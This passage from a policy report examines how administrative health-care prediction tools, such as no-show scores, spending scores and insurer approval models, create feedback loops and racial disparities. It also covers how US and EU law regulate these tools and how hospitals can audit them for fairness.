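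Correct predictions also distort the data when doctors act on them. If doctors prevent the deaths that a model predicts, the new records show dangerous symptoms followed by survival, and a model retrained on those records will underestimate the danger. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) analysed this problem mathematically, and *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) simulated it. In the simulation, acting on the model was assumed to prevent only 5% of the deaths it correctly predicted. After one retraining, the share of survivors whom the model correctly identified fell from 44% to 27%.

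In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) warn that the models that help patients most may look the least accurate, and that doctors may stop using them for that reason.

Scores that predict spending could create feedback loops in either direction. A woman who has trouble getting to a doctor has low bills and so a low score. She gets no nurse to help her, and her bills stay low the next year. But if another patient's nurse prevents a hospital stay, his bills fall, and a model retrained on his record will underestimate what similar patients cost without a nurse. Obermeyer's team measured the racial gap in one hospital's scores, but not what happened to it after retraining. Both loops therefore remain hypotheses for spending scores, and the intensive care simulations are the closest evidence.

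They may exaggerate the effect for this kind of tool. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) compares a sepsis model with a Scottish score that predicts emergency admissions over the next year. Staff may respond to a sepsis alert within minutes. Emergency admissions have many causes, and family doctors respond to the Scottish score in different ways, so the score probably influences the outcome less.

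*A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) stated that nobody had yet observed such feedback loops in health care. The later work described here is still mostly theory and simulation. The real-world case that Adam and colleagues (2022) cite comes from house prices, where an analysis found that the property website Zillow's estimates amplified pricing errors.

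### Outcomes that nobody records

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains selective labels with the example of a judge who keeps a defendant in jail before trial and so never learns whether the defendant would have come back to court. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), computer scientists formalized the problem in 2017, but medical researchers had long studied a closely related one, verification bias. If doctors give a definitive test only to patients who already look ill, they cannot tell how many cases they miss among the rest.

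Insurers have the same difficulty. When an insurer approves a stay in a rehabilitation facility, later claims show roughly how the patient did, but when it denies one, nobody finds out whether the stay would have helped. A successful appeal does show that the insurer changed its mind. AMIA, an association of health informatics specialists, recommends using the outcomes of appeals to improve AI tools, but most patients never appeal.

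Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests from each of two groups, and 300 of the denials in each group are wrong. In group A, 20% of the wrongly denied patients appeal. In group B, whose members have less help with paperwork, 2% do. Every appeal succeeds, and nobody appeals a correct denial.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 300 | 300 |
| Reversed on appeal | 60 | 6 |
| Error rate that the insurer sees | 6% | 0.6% |
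| True error rate | 30% | 30% |

A model trained to treat every unreversed denial as correct would estimate that denials in group B are one-tenth as likely to be wrong. It might then recommend more denials in that group, and few of the new errors would show up in the data. Checking for bias only among approved patients would not solve this. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that a gap measured only among accepted people is a poor estimate of the gap in the whole population.

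Researchers have measured the low appeal rates and, to some extent, one reason for them, which is cost. *Variation in medical claim denials* cites a study in which appeals cost about half as much as the revenue that insurers had denied. The effect on retrained models has only been argued, not measured. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision Making* warns that AI could reinforce unjust patterns of past denials, and *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* says it is unresolved what data such systems learn from.

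In an interview for PBS's *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims*, law professor Jennifer Oliva said that insurers could use past claims to pick out expensive patients who are unlikely to appeal. She offered this as a worst case, not as something she had found an insurer doing.

### When people adapt to the measure

In Medicare's prior authorization pilot, the technology companies' pay depends partly on how many of their denials are overturned when patients or doctors appeal. A company could do well on this measure by making fewer mistakes, or by making its mistakes where nobody is likely to appeal, which is the kind of problem Goodhart's law describes. The measure alone cannot distinguish the two.

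Goodhart's law overlaps with performative prediction, but *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) cautions against treating them as the same idea. In the no-show loop, nobody is trying to influence a measure, and a patient who gives up on a crowded clinic may not know she has a score.

Health care providers have a reason to adapt their billing codes to what insurers accept. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* describes a model that identifies claims an insurer is likely to reject, so that a provider's staff can review them before submission. In a test on 139,615 billed items, the 20% that the model rated riskiest included half of all denials. Some of the resulting changes correct real errors. But if the insurer later trains a model on the revised claims, that model will partly learn what providers think the insurer will accept.

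The choice of diagnosis codes can also decide whether an insurer approves a request. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) describes a hypothetical patient who probably has a harmless condition but might have a serious one. Her overall risk is 5.6% when every possible diagnosis and its probability are included, which is high enough for approval. Under its rule, the insurer denies the request if it lists only the harmless conditions, while listing only the serious ones makes her risk appear to be about 18%.

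More thorough coding could undermine one of the better remedies for biased spending scores, which is to predict the number of chronic conditions instead of cost. In the earlier example, an AI scribe recorded a man's high blood pressure as well as his diabetes, which raised his count of conditions from one to two although his health had not changed. A similar patient at a clinic without a scribe would still have a count of one, and could lose his place in a care programme to the first man.

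Billing levels have risen for disputed reasons, and insurers have responded by cutting payments. The claim that changed codes then distort retrained models rests mostly on argument rather than measurement. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* comes closest to measuring this effect. It tested how models would have performed in the years after their training. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis, where the outcomes came from hospital billing codes. The researchers suspect that changes in coding caused the shift, but they did not test that explanation.

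### Ways to break a loop

Random exceptions are the most direct remedy. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a holdout set, a randomly chosen group of patients who get the usual care without a score. Developers then retrain the model on this group's records, which the score has not affected. Patients who were scored but not treated are a poor substitute, because staff may have had reasons for not treating them.

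A larger holdout set produces a better model but leaves more people without the benefit of the score. Under the team's assumptions, the total cost at the best holdout size grows in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the size of the population. A population 1,000 times larger would therefore have 100 times the total cost, or a tenth as much per person.

Withholding a useful medical score from some patients is hard to justify, even if others benefit later. Adam and colleagues also doubted that doctors would trust a system that made random decisions about similar patients. With administrative tools, however, the random exceptions can often favour the patient. A clinic could randomly choose a tenth of the patients it would normally double-book and give each of them their own slot. In the no-show illustration, these patients' no-show rate would fall back to 20%, while the others' stayed at 40%.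 Dividing the 20-point difference by 40 gives a g of 0.5.

An insurer could likewise approve a small random share of the requests it would otherwise deny, leaving out any treatment that might be dangerous, and follow what happens to those patients. It would pay for some unnecessary care, but it would find out, without relying on appeals, how many of its denials are mistakes.

Existing differences between reviewers can sometimes serve the same purpose. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) relies on the fact that one decision-maker may approve a case that another would reject. If an insurer assigns similar requests to strict and lenient reviewers more or less at random, the lenient reviewers' approvals show what would have happened to some of the patients the strict reviewers turned down.

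Outcomes measured independently of the decision also help. A blood test is less likely than a billing code to change with an insurer's payment rules, and random rechecks of denials, like the inspector general's, do not depend on patients appealing. However, a blood test result can still reflect earlier decisions about who got treatment, and someone rechecking a denial sees only what is in the file.

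Developers can also keep some older records as a fixed reference. *Who's afraid of synthetic data?*, which covers models trained partly on artificial records, recommends setting aside real examples that developers never use for training. For an administrative tool, these could be records from before its launch, until changes in patients or services make them outdated.

Organizations need to record what they did with each prediction. A no-show record is much more useful if it also shows the patient's score, whether the clinic called her and whether it double-booked her slot. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues note that hospitals may not record such actions. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking the people whom predictions affect.

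Tracking which patients doctors acted on may not be enough to repair a model. In a simulation by Vaid and colleagues, giving the new model this information, or leaving those patients out, recovered some of the lost accuracy, but the model still wrongly flagged too many survivors. Adam and colleagues had more success in their simulation by dropping every patient the old model had flagged.

Good records also allow a different kind of model, which Balcarcel and colleagues describe as prediction under intervention. It would estimate a patient's chance of missing her visit both if the clinic calls her and if it does not. Unless the clinic makes random exceptions in whom it calls, those estimates depend on the records containing everything that influenced whom the staff called. Some of that may be missing, for example if a receptionist phones patients she knows are struggling but does not write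 down why.

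## Why medical software and discrimination rules miss these tools

A US hospital can usually start using a no-show model or a payment score without a regulator's approval. Federal medical device law covers software intended to diagnose or treat patients, and it explicitly excludes administrative software. Federal civil rights law bans discrimination by hospitals and insurers that receive federal money, including in booking and billing, but the rule that requires hospitals to look for bias in their software mostly doesn't cover those uses.

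### Intended use, not effect on patients

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed five kinds of software from the legal definition of a device. One kind, described in section 520(o)(1)(A) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, is software intended "for administrative support of a health care facility". The provision's examples, reprinted in FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024), include appointment schedules, billing, admissions, benefit eligibility, population health management and the analysis of past claims "to predict future utilization or cost-effectiveness". The last example fairly describes the spending score that Obermeyer's team studied.

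FDA wrote in *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) that it had not historically treated most of these functions as devices, so the law changed less in practice than it might seem. But before 2016 the agency could have decided on its own to start treating a spending score as a device. Now it would need a new law or one of the narrow exceptions described below.

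Whether FDA considers software a medical device depends on its intended use. In FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator*, an online questionnaire for developers, the step on administrative software first asks whether the function is intended to support the administration of a health care facility. If the answer is yes, the product is "likely not a device". The step does not ask how software errors would affect patients. According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims (2026), FDA can judge intended use from labels, advertising and promotional claims, so a vendor's description of its product can strongly affect whether FDA considers it a device.

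Suppose two companies sell the same formula for predicting which patients will be hospitalized next year. One markets it to doctors deciding whose heart medication to change, and the other to managers deciding which patients get regular calls from a nurse. The first company has to work out whether its product is a medical device, while the second can point to the words "population health management" to argue that its product isn't one. In either case, a sick patient with a wrongly low score could miss needed care.

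Software that advises doctors can also fall outside device law, but on stricter terms. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals from the body, it must work with medical information, it must support a health professional's decisions on prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and it must allow the professional to review the basis for each recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on the software. The exclusion for administrative software has no such review condition, so a vendor can avoid regulation without showing a scheduler the basis for a recommendation, even though the scheduler, unlike a doctor, cannot examine the patient.

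FDA has recently loosened its approach to clinical software too. The same guidance, issued in January 2026, lets some products that give only one recommendation avoid device requirements. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, explains that products that calculate a risk score may now qualify as well. The difference in oversight between clinical and administrative scores may therefore be shrinking because FDA is regulating the clinical ones less.

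Congress left FDA two ways to regulate administrative software. First, the exclusion does not apply to software that meets the criteria for class III, the highest-risk device class. Second, FDA can bring a function back under device law if it finds that the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. To do so, it must give notice, take comments, and then issue a final order. The second route depends on the effect on patients, but FDA needs evidence of harm to use it.

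A single product can also contain both regulated and unregulated functions. A hospital's record system might include a tool that analyses heart signals, which is a device, and a model that predicts which patients will miss appointments, which is not. Bass, Berry & Sims warn that software can become a device when its maker adds features that analyse data, predict risk or suggest a diagnosis. But adding no-show predictions to a booking tool would probably not make it a device.

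### One adverse event report in two years

The Cures Act requires a public report every two years on the risks and benefits of the excluded software. FDA's 2024 report, the fourth, covers July 2022 to July 2024 and contains one adverse event report for administrative software. A user of a radiology management system added notes to one scan request and opened another before saving, and the first request never reached the scheduling queue. The person who reported the event knew of no harm to a patient but said the fault could have delayed a scan.

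One report in two years, for software used at thousands of hospitals, is very weak evidence of safety. FDA acknowledges that nobody has to report adverse events from non-device software and that its report may therefore understate them.

A legal duty to report would only partly help, because most of the harms described earlier do not look like incidents. The radiology fault was a malfunction that a user could see, but an optimizer that books two patients who are likely to miss their visits into the same slot is working as designed. The patient who waits may not know that a score exists, and the receptionist notices only that the morning is busy. A racial gap in waiting times appears when someone compares thousands of visits, so no single visit would prompt a report.

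FDA's definitions also set a high bar. In its report, FDA defines a negative impact on patient safety as a risk that leads to a serious event such as death, hospitalization or permanent damage. Tammy Dobbs, the Arkansas woman who lost 24 hours of home help a week, might have suffered such an event as a result. But someone would have had to trace it to the state's formula and then voluntarily report it to a federal agency that does not regulate the formula.

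A separate part of the report, on benefits and risks to health, uses a much broader definition of health that includes social well-being, and it draws on published studies. The studies of administrative software covered subjects such as a hospital pharmacy's stock control, an app for mothers with substance use disorder and tools for spotting patients who need an interpreter. None was about predictive overbooking or the use of spending scores to choose patients, partly because the two-year window left out Obermeyer's 2019 paper. Across all five kinds of software, FDA found more benefits than risks, as could be expected from the sources it used.

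On 2 December 2026, FDA's web page for the series, *Reports on Non-Device Software Functions* (2026), still described the next edition as in preparation. It is due around 13 December under the law's two-year cycle. FDA asked for comments between 14 July and 13 August, and Bass, Berry & Sims lists staff training, the transparency of software outputs and overreliance among the topics that interested FDA.

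Hospitals could have used that request to describe what they have learned from scheduling and billing software. The American Hospital Association (2026), which has nearly 5,000 members, sent five pages on clinical decision support, wellness products and AI devices, but did not discuss administrative software, which has spread rapidly in hospitals.

### A duty to look for bias, with an exception

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued new rules under it, including 45 CFR 92.210, which deals with "patient care decision support tools".

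The rule in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) gives hospitals and insurers three duties. First, they must not discriminate through their use of such tools. Second, they must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use inputs that measure race, sex, age or another protected trait and, third, to reduce the risk of discrimination from using each one. The second and third duties took effect in May 2025.

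A hospital's duty to reduce the risk of discrimination from a listed tool covers more than the traits the tool measures. The commercial spending score that Obermeyer studied used age and sex, which would be enough to put it on a hospital's list. The hospital would then have to reduce the risk of racial discrimination too, even though the score did not use race. A model with no protected traits among its inputs would not trigger the duty, even if it used postcodes or past no-shows that correlate with race.

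The HHS rule covers a tool only if a hospital or insurer uses it "to support clinical decision-making". The tool need not be AI, or even software, so a points table like Stanford's vaccine formula could qualify. HHS first proposed to cover "clinical algorithms" but changed the term in the final version, and Fierce Healthcare reported that the new definition was narrower.

In the explanation published with its final rule, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024), HHS treated prior authorization tools as covered, but scheduling, medical coding and billing tools as outside the rule "when such activities are unrelated to clinical decision-making affecting patient care".

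A hospital might argue that the last clause only describes scheduling and billing, as tasks that are by nature unrelated to clinical decisions. A patient would read it as a condition, so that a scheduling tool is exempt only as long as it has nothing to do with clinical decisions. The word "when" favours reading it as a condition.

Even on that reading, many harmful tools stay exempt, because a tool has to be related to clinical decision-making and an effect on care is not enough. Double-booking affects patient care, for example, but a clerk or program that fills a slot based on predicted attendance isn't making a clinical decision. The table applies this reading to the main kinds of tool. A court could disagree with any of the judgments in the last column.

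| Tool | Closest example in the device exclusion | Does 45 CFR 92.210 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| No-show score used for double-booking | Appointment schedules | Probably not |
| Ranking of a surgical waiting list by medical urgency | Appointment schedules, though its medical purpose could make it a device | Probably |
| Spending score used to choose patients for a nurse's help | Past claims used to predict future utilization | Probably |
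| Insurer's prior authorization model | Determination of health benefit eligibility | Yes |
| Software that suggests billing codes | Claims or billing information | Not unless the codes also guide care |
| Payment score used to demand a deposit before treatment | Financial records | Probably not |

The device exclusion does not clearly cover the insurer's model, because an insurer may not be a "health care facility". Even so, device law probably does not apply to the model if its purpose is to decide what the insurer will pay for.

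The billing row shows how a tool's status can change after a hospital buys it. When software suggests a diagnosis code for a claim, the code has no clinical use. But if the hospital later counts patients' diagnosis codes to choose whom a nurse should call, the suggestion affects who gets care. By then, the hospital may have long since decided that the coding tool was exempt.

Tools outside section 92.210 still fall under the general ban on discrimination in section 92.101. The ban applies to a "health program or activity", which the rules define to include all the operations of a hospital, clinic or health insurer. A clinic that gave patients worse appointments because of their race, sex or disability would violate the ban, whatever software it used.

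The general ban also casts some doubt on Samorani's statement to Healthcare Brew that clinics may use any characteristic to predict no-shows. Epic's early model included ethnicity. If a clinic double-booked a patient partly because her ethnicity raised her no-show score, she could argue that it had treated her worse on the basis of national origin or race. Using the same score to offer her a lift would be easier to defend.

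The general ban on discrimination does not require hospitals to look for it, so a hospital breaks no rule by never examining its booking software. Someone else has to discover the discrimination first, but the hospital holds the data needed to find it.

### The end of disparate impact enforcement under Title VI

In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the gender identity provisions of the 2024 rules. In a notice in the Federal Register (2026), HHS confirmed that the other provisions remain in force. The court did not remove section 92.210, which was still in the official code in mid-July 2026.

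A week later, on 23 July 2026, HHS announced a final rule that matters more for software. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes, and HHS's regulations under it had long covered disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination. The new rule, effective immediately, ended liability for disparate impact. The Department of Justice (2025) had made the same change to its own Title VI regulations the previous December.

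*HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026), by LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of care for older people, lists the provisions that HHS deleted. One had barred methods of running a programme that have the effect of discriminating by race. Predictive overbooking is close to a textbook example of such a method, given the racial gap in waiting times that Samorani's team found. LeadingAge also notes that HHS did not ask for public comment first.

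Individuals already could not sue under that provision, because the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private parties cannot bring disparate impact claims under Title VI. Only the government could enforce the provision, and now it will not. The change therefore ends government investigations and negotiated settlements under it, which can matter a good deal when the evidence is in a hospital's scheduling system.

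HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates intentional discrimination. That is unlikely to help much with software. In a 1979 sex discrimination case, the Supreme Court held that intent means acting because of an effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. A clinic that overbooks to fill empty slots, knowing that Black patients wait longer as a result, could truthfully say that it overbooks in spite of that effect.

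The change's effect on section 1557 is unclear. Section 92.101 requires hospitals to follow the specific prohibitions in HHS's Title VI regulations, which used to include the deleted provision. That suggests the health care rules have also lost their explicit ban on racially unequal effects. But the general wording of 92.101 and 92.210 has not changed, and LeadingAge describes the July rule as limited to Title VI, which would leave HHS's separate regulations on disability and age unchanged. A patient with a disability who is repeatedly put in double-booked slots may now have a stronger federal case than a Black patient with the same complaint.

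State law may fill some of the gap, since the section 1557 rules do not override state laws that offer more protection. New York's 2019 challenge to Impact Pro, for example, did not depend on showing intent.

HHS defends the change by arguing that the old provisions gave hospitals a reason to make decisions by race. Paula Stannard, who directs its Office for Civil Rights, said the department would not press hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic." The concern has some basis in scheduling, where Samorani's most successful remedy uses race to even out waits between racial groups. Other remedies, such as calling patients instead of double-booking them or capping the number of shared slots, do not take race into account.

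The National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, warned in *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections* that discriminatory effects in health care would become harder to identify, prevent and remedy. This seems right for software, because these tools usually do harm through unintended unequal effects.

The July rule may also discourage hospitals from fixing a racial gap they have found. HHS deleted a provision that let a funded programme give special consideration to race to reach groups it underserved. The section 1557 rules still allow "nondiscriminatory steps" to overcome limited participation by a protected group, but a cautious lawyer might doubt that an optimizer that uses race qualifies. A hospital could then face more legal risk for correcting a racial gap in waiting times than for leaving it alone.

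### What vendors have to disclose

Hospitals could check their tools more easily if vendors had to explain them. Certification rules for electronic health records, which the federal health IT office (ONC) adopted in a rule known as HTI-1, have required something close to this since January 2025. A developer that supplies a predictive tool as part of a certified record system must give users 31 pieces of information about it, including its intended use, the data used to train it and how the developer tested it for validity and fairness.

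Unlike device law, these rules do not depend on a tool's clinical purpose. ONC defined a predictive tool as a model that learns relationships from training data and produces an output to support decisions. That definition is broad enough to include a no-show model that comes with the record system.

The requirement still has large gaps. It applies to tools that the record system's developer supplies, so a hospital's own model, or one from an outside company, does not automatically come with the same information. The requirement mostly does not cover insurers' software. The information goes to the hospital's staff, and patients have no right to it under these rules. The rules also do not require anyone to act on the information, so a hospital could read that a vendor never tested its model for fairness and still use it.

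In December 2025 ONC proposed dropping these disclosure requirements as part of HTI-5, a broad cut to its certification rules that it said would reduce the burden on developers. Without the requirements, a hospital that wants to know how a model was built would have to negotiate for the information in its contract, which a large health system can do more easily than a small rural hospital.

### How European law divides the same tools

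European Union device law also depends on intended use. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring, prediction or treatment of disease. Much as in the United States, official EU guidance treats hospital information systems for admissions, appointments, insurance and billing as outside the definition.

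The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists high-risk uses of AI by area of life, and several concern access to care. One entry covers AI that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to decide who is eligible for essential public benefits and services, including health care, or to reduce or withdraw those benefits and services. An AI system that cut disabled people's hours of home help, as Arkansas's formula did, would fit that description. Another entry covers emergency patient triage and ambulance dispatch, and a third covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance.

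Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. They must also report serious incidents, which the Act defines to include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A pattern of unlawful discrimination could therefore be reportable even if no one died or went to hospital, which is not the case under FDA's definition of a safety impact.

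The list has gaps, however. An ordinary no-show model affects when a patient is seen, not whether she is eligible for care, so it is probably not high-risk, even in a public hospital. A private insurer's software for approving individual treatments does not clearly fall under the insurance entry, which concerns risk and price. Billing codes are not on the list. The Act also covers only AI, so it excludes a formula whose rules people wrote entirely by hand, such as the one Stanford's staff wrote.

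A system on the list can avoid high-risk status if it poses no significant risk and performs only a limited role, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a human assessment. This exemption could cover software that files referral letters by department. It never covers profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, such as health, reliability or behaviour, so it excludes software that ranks the patients in those letters by predicted need. The developer first decides for itself whether the exemption applies, and must record its reasons if it relies on it.

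Under the Act as adopted, the duties for listed uses would begin on 2 August 2026, and those for AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. It said that the technical standards that developers need to comply with the Act were late.

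Europe and the United States now differ more on discrimination law than on software rules. A European directive from 2000 bans practices that indirectly discriminate by racial or ethnic origin, including in health care, unless they have a legitimate aim and are an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. This is close to the disparate impact standard that HHS has given up. But many European hospitals do not record patients' ethnicity, so a patient there may have much weaker evidence than an American patient, despite having a stronger legal claim. The AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to process such sensitive data to detect bias, under strict conditions.

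### Secrecy and the purchasing office

Even where a rule applies, someone has to be able to see what the software does to enforce it. Vendors often treat their formulas, training data and test results as trade secrets. Obermeyer's study depended on rare access to one hospital's data. The plaintiffs in the nH Predict suit waited more than two years for an order giving them documents about the tool, and the order excluded its source code and data.

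Bass, Berry & Sims describe some clinical software companies that stay outside device law by showing doctors the data, sources and logic behind a recommendation, and others that withhold this information, which is often proprietary, and so have their products regulated. A vendor of scheduling software can keep all such information secret and still stay unregulated.

The EU's Court of Justice limited this kind of secrecy in February 2025, in a case about an automated credit check. It ruled that a company cannot refuse to explain an automated decision to the person affected just by citing trade secrets. The company has to give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs the two sides' interests. The right to an explanation applies only to fully automated decisions that have a legal or similarly serious effect, so it would probably not help a patient whose slot a clerk had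 double-booked.

The way hospitals adopt administrative tools adds to the problem. A tool that predicts sepsis usually goes before a committee that includes doctors and nurses, who are used to asking which patients it could harm. Scheduling and billing software more often comes in through operations or finance, where staff tend to ask whether it will fill appointment slots and collect bills. When a model comes with the record system, a manager may only have to turn it on, with no separate purchase.

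The San Francisco team that spotted the problem in Epic's no-show model had clinical and informatics training, and no regulator had told it to look. A finance team reviewing the same inputs might well have seen them as useful predictors.

These causes reinforce each other. Device law does not require vendors to produce evidence about patients, so purchasing offices have none to review. Because nobody asks for this evidence, a vendor that paid for a careful study of waiting times by race would gain little from it and might create evidence for a lawsuit.

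### The case for leaving these tools out

Device law excludes administrative software for good reasons. Most of this software is a calendar, a stock list or a billing ledger. If the law treated all of it as a medical device, a hospital might have to prove the safety of a program that tracks supplies. Many of the tools that do affect patients clearly help them. FDA's 2024 report describes an emergency department that changed its record system to flag patients who needed an interpreter. Staff then recognized the need more often and used interpreters more. A long regulatory review would have delayed this change, and might have kept a small hospital from trying it at all.

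The hospitals' association makes a similar argument about clinical software, where the stakes are usually higher. It has urged FDA not to put up barriers to decision support that is only one of many inputs into a doctor's judgment. If that holds for treatment advice, it should hold even more for reminders and staff schedules. The comparison is weaker for tools whose output nobody reviews, such as software that double-books appointments automatically.

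Device regulation might also fail to catch the harms that matter most. Reviewers normally check whether a product does what its maker intends. The spending score in Obermeyer's study could have passed because it predicted spending accurately. The hospitals' association told the FDA that existing device frameworks do not yet fully account for bias in AI models or drift in their accuracy over time.

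The harm also often depends on how the hospital uses the tool. A no-show score can lead to a phone call in one clinic and a double-booked slot in another, and a reviewer who sees only the vendor's product cannot know which will happen. This is a strong argument against requiring approval of each product before sale, but a weaker one against rules for the hospitals that use them, such as section 92.210.

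Most of these tools pose little risk to the average patient, but small risks can add up to harm for many patients when a tool is widely used. Suppose that for every 10,000 letters it processes, referral software wrongly marks one urgent letter as routine. A clinic that receives 5,000 letters a year would see the error once every two years and probably take it for a fluke. If the vendor's customers handle 20 million letters a year, the software delays care for 2,000 urgent patients annually. Only someone who collects reports from many clinics would notice the pattern.

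Existing law, including civil rights law, malpractice suits and the rules on insurers' decisions, offers another defense of the exclusion, but a weaker one since July 2026. Malpractice law deals mainly with care that fell below a professional standard, and a long wait in a crowded clinic rarely qualifies. The insurance rules mostly concern medical necessity and do not cover a hospital's booking system. Now that federal disparate impact enforcement under Title VI has ended, patients may have no practical federal remedy for a racial gap that nobody intended.

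Congress could keep administrative software excluded from device regulation but add a duty to report serious problems with the few kinds of administrative tool that ration care. This would cost far less than treating those tools as devices. The reports would miss gaps that appear only in aggregate data, but they would give the FDA some of the evidence it needs to use its existing power over software likely to cause serious harm.

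## Testing an administrative tool for harm

A hospital can often use records it already keeps to check whether its booking software makes some groups of patients wait longer. The hospital needs to know how the software scored each patient, what staff did with the score and what happened next. In an audit, it compares these systematically and acts on the result.

### The steps of an audit

Suppose a clinic double-books patients whose no-show score is above 30%. An audit of that score has seven steps.

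1. List the tools and the actions they trigger. The entry for this one should read "double-books patients who score above 30%", because "predicts no-shows" leaves out the part that affects patients.
2. Name the intended goal. The clinic wants to fill its slots without long waits for the people who come.
3. Compare the goal with the proxy label. The model predicts missed visits, so nothing in its training reflects how long anyone waits.
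4. Measure results by group, such as minutes waited by race, language, disability and type of insurance.
5. Trace the cause of any gap. Medicaid patients might wait longer because the clinic double-books them more, or because they tend to book its busiest sessions. Comparing patients within the same session helps to separate the two.
6. Change the tool or its use. The clinic could call high scorers instead of double-booking them, or switch to the revised scheduling objective that evens out waits between groups.
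7. Measure again, in the same way.

Rebocho, Marques and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare*, reviewed 66 documents and described audit frameworks that follow a similar order. They found no formal requirement for how often to repeat an audit. They also explain that a general limit on acceptable gaps is hard to set because the right limit depends on the tool and its patients. A clinic therefore has to set its own limit, preferably before it sees the results.

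The right measure depends on what the tool does to people.

| Tool | What to compare between groups | A reassuring figure that can hide harm |
|---|---|---|
| No-show score used for double-booking | Minutes waited by patients who attend | Accuracy of the no-show predictions |
| Queue or referral ranking | Days to treatment among equally urgent patients | Average wait for everyone |
| Care management score | Health needs of patients at the cut-off | Accuracy of the cost predictions |
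| Insurer's approval tool | Denials later reversed, and errors in a random sample of all denials | Share of denials that a doctor signed |
| Payment score | Share of patients eligible for charity care whom the hospital sends to collections | Money collected |

UC Davis Health's audit of its care management score covered 114,311 people. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* reports that the score underestimated the risk of hospitalization for African American, Hispanic, Asian American and Pacific Islander, and multiracial patients, relative to White patients. It also underestimated the risk for people in disadvantaged neighbourhoods. The gaps were modest. If the published coefficients are log-odds, as is usual for this method, African American patients had about 14% higher odds of hospitalization than White patients with the same score.

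The team could not choose the label, because the health system had already decided to reduce unplanned admissions and emergency visits. But the team learned from some patients that other demands on their time made it hard to answer the phone. Staff started calling at different times of day to address this problem, which no change to the model would have fixed.

### Fairness criteria and why they conflict

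Measuring results by group requires a definition of fair treatment, and the common definitions can contradict each other. *Towards Fair Predictions* (Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into three families. Independence means that a tool selects the same share of each group. Separation means that it does so among people with the same actual outcome. Sufficiency means that people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their group. A score that is calibrated within each group meets this last definition.

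The table applies these criteria to the invented clinic described earlier, which had perfectly calibrated scores and double-booked everyone with a score of 40%.

| Criterion | Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Share of all patients double-booked | 10% | 30% |
| Separation | Share of no-shows whom the clinic had double-booked | 31% | 63% |
| Separation | Share of attending patients whom the clinic had double-booked | 7% | 22% |
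| Sufficiency | Share of double-booked patients who miss the visit | 40% | 40% |

The clinic passes only the last test, and no amount of tuning would let it pass them all. Let p be a group's no-show rate, v the share of its double-booked patients who miss their visit, t the share of its no-shows whom the clinic double-booked, and f the share of its attending patients whom the clinic double-booked. Counting the patients in each category gives:

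f = t × p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v

The no-show rate is 13% in group A and 19% in group B, so the ratio of missed to kept appointments is 57% higher in B. If the model flags the same share of no-shows in both groups, and the same share of flagged patients miss their appointments, then the share of attending patients it wrongly flags must also be 57% higher in group B. All three measures can be equal across the groups only if the groups have the same no-show rate or the model predicts perfectly.

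An auditor therefore has to choose a measure, and it makes sense to base the choice on whom a mistake hurts. Double-booking hurts people who attend, so f matters most. When the tool hands out something good, such as a nurse's help, the auditor would compare what share of the people who need it get it.

The clinic could bring f down to 7% in group B by double-booking only 93 of its 300 high scorers, but it would then have fewer shared slots to offer people on the waiting list. It would also be treating patients with the same score differently by group, which raises the legal problems described earlier.

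### When there are too few places

If patients compete for the same places, a model can be accurate within every group and still put one group last. Suppose sick people in group A score 80 and healthy ones 60, while sick people in group B score 50 and healthy ones 30. The AUC within each group is a perfect 1, because every sick person scores higher than every healthy one, but healthy people in A still rank ahead of sick people in B.

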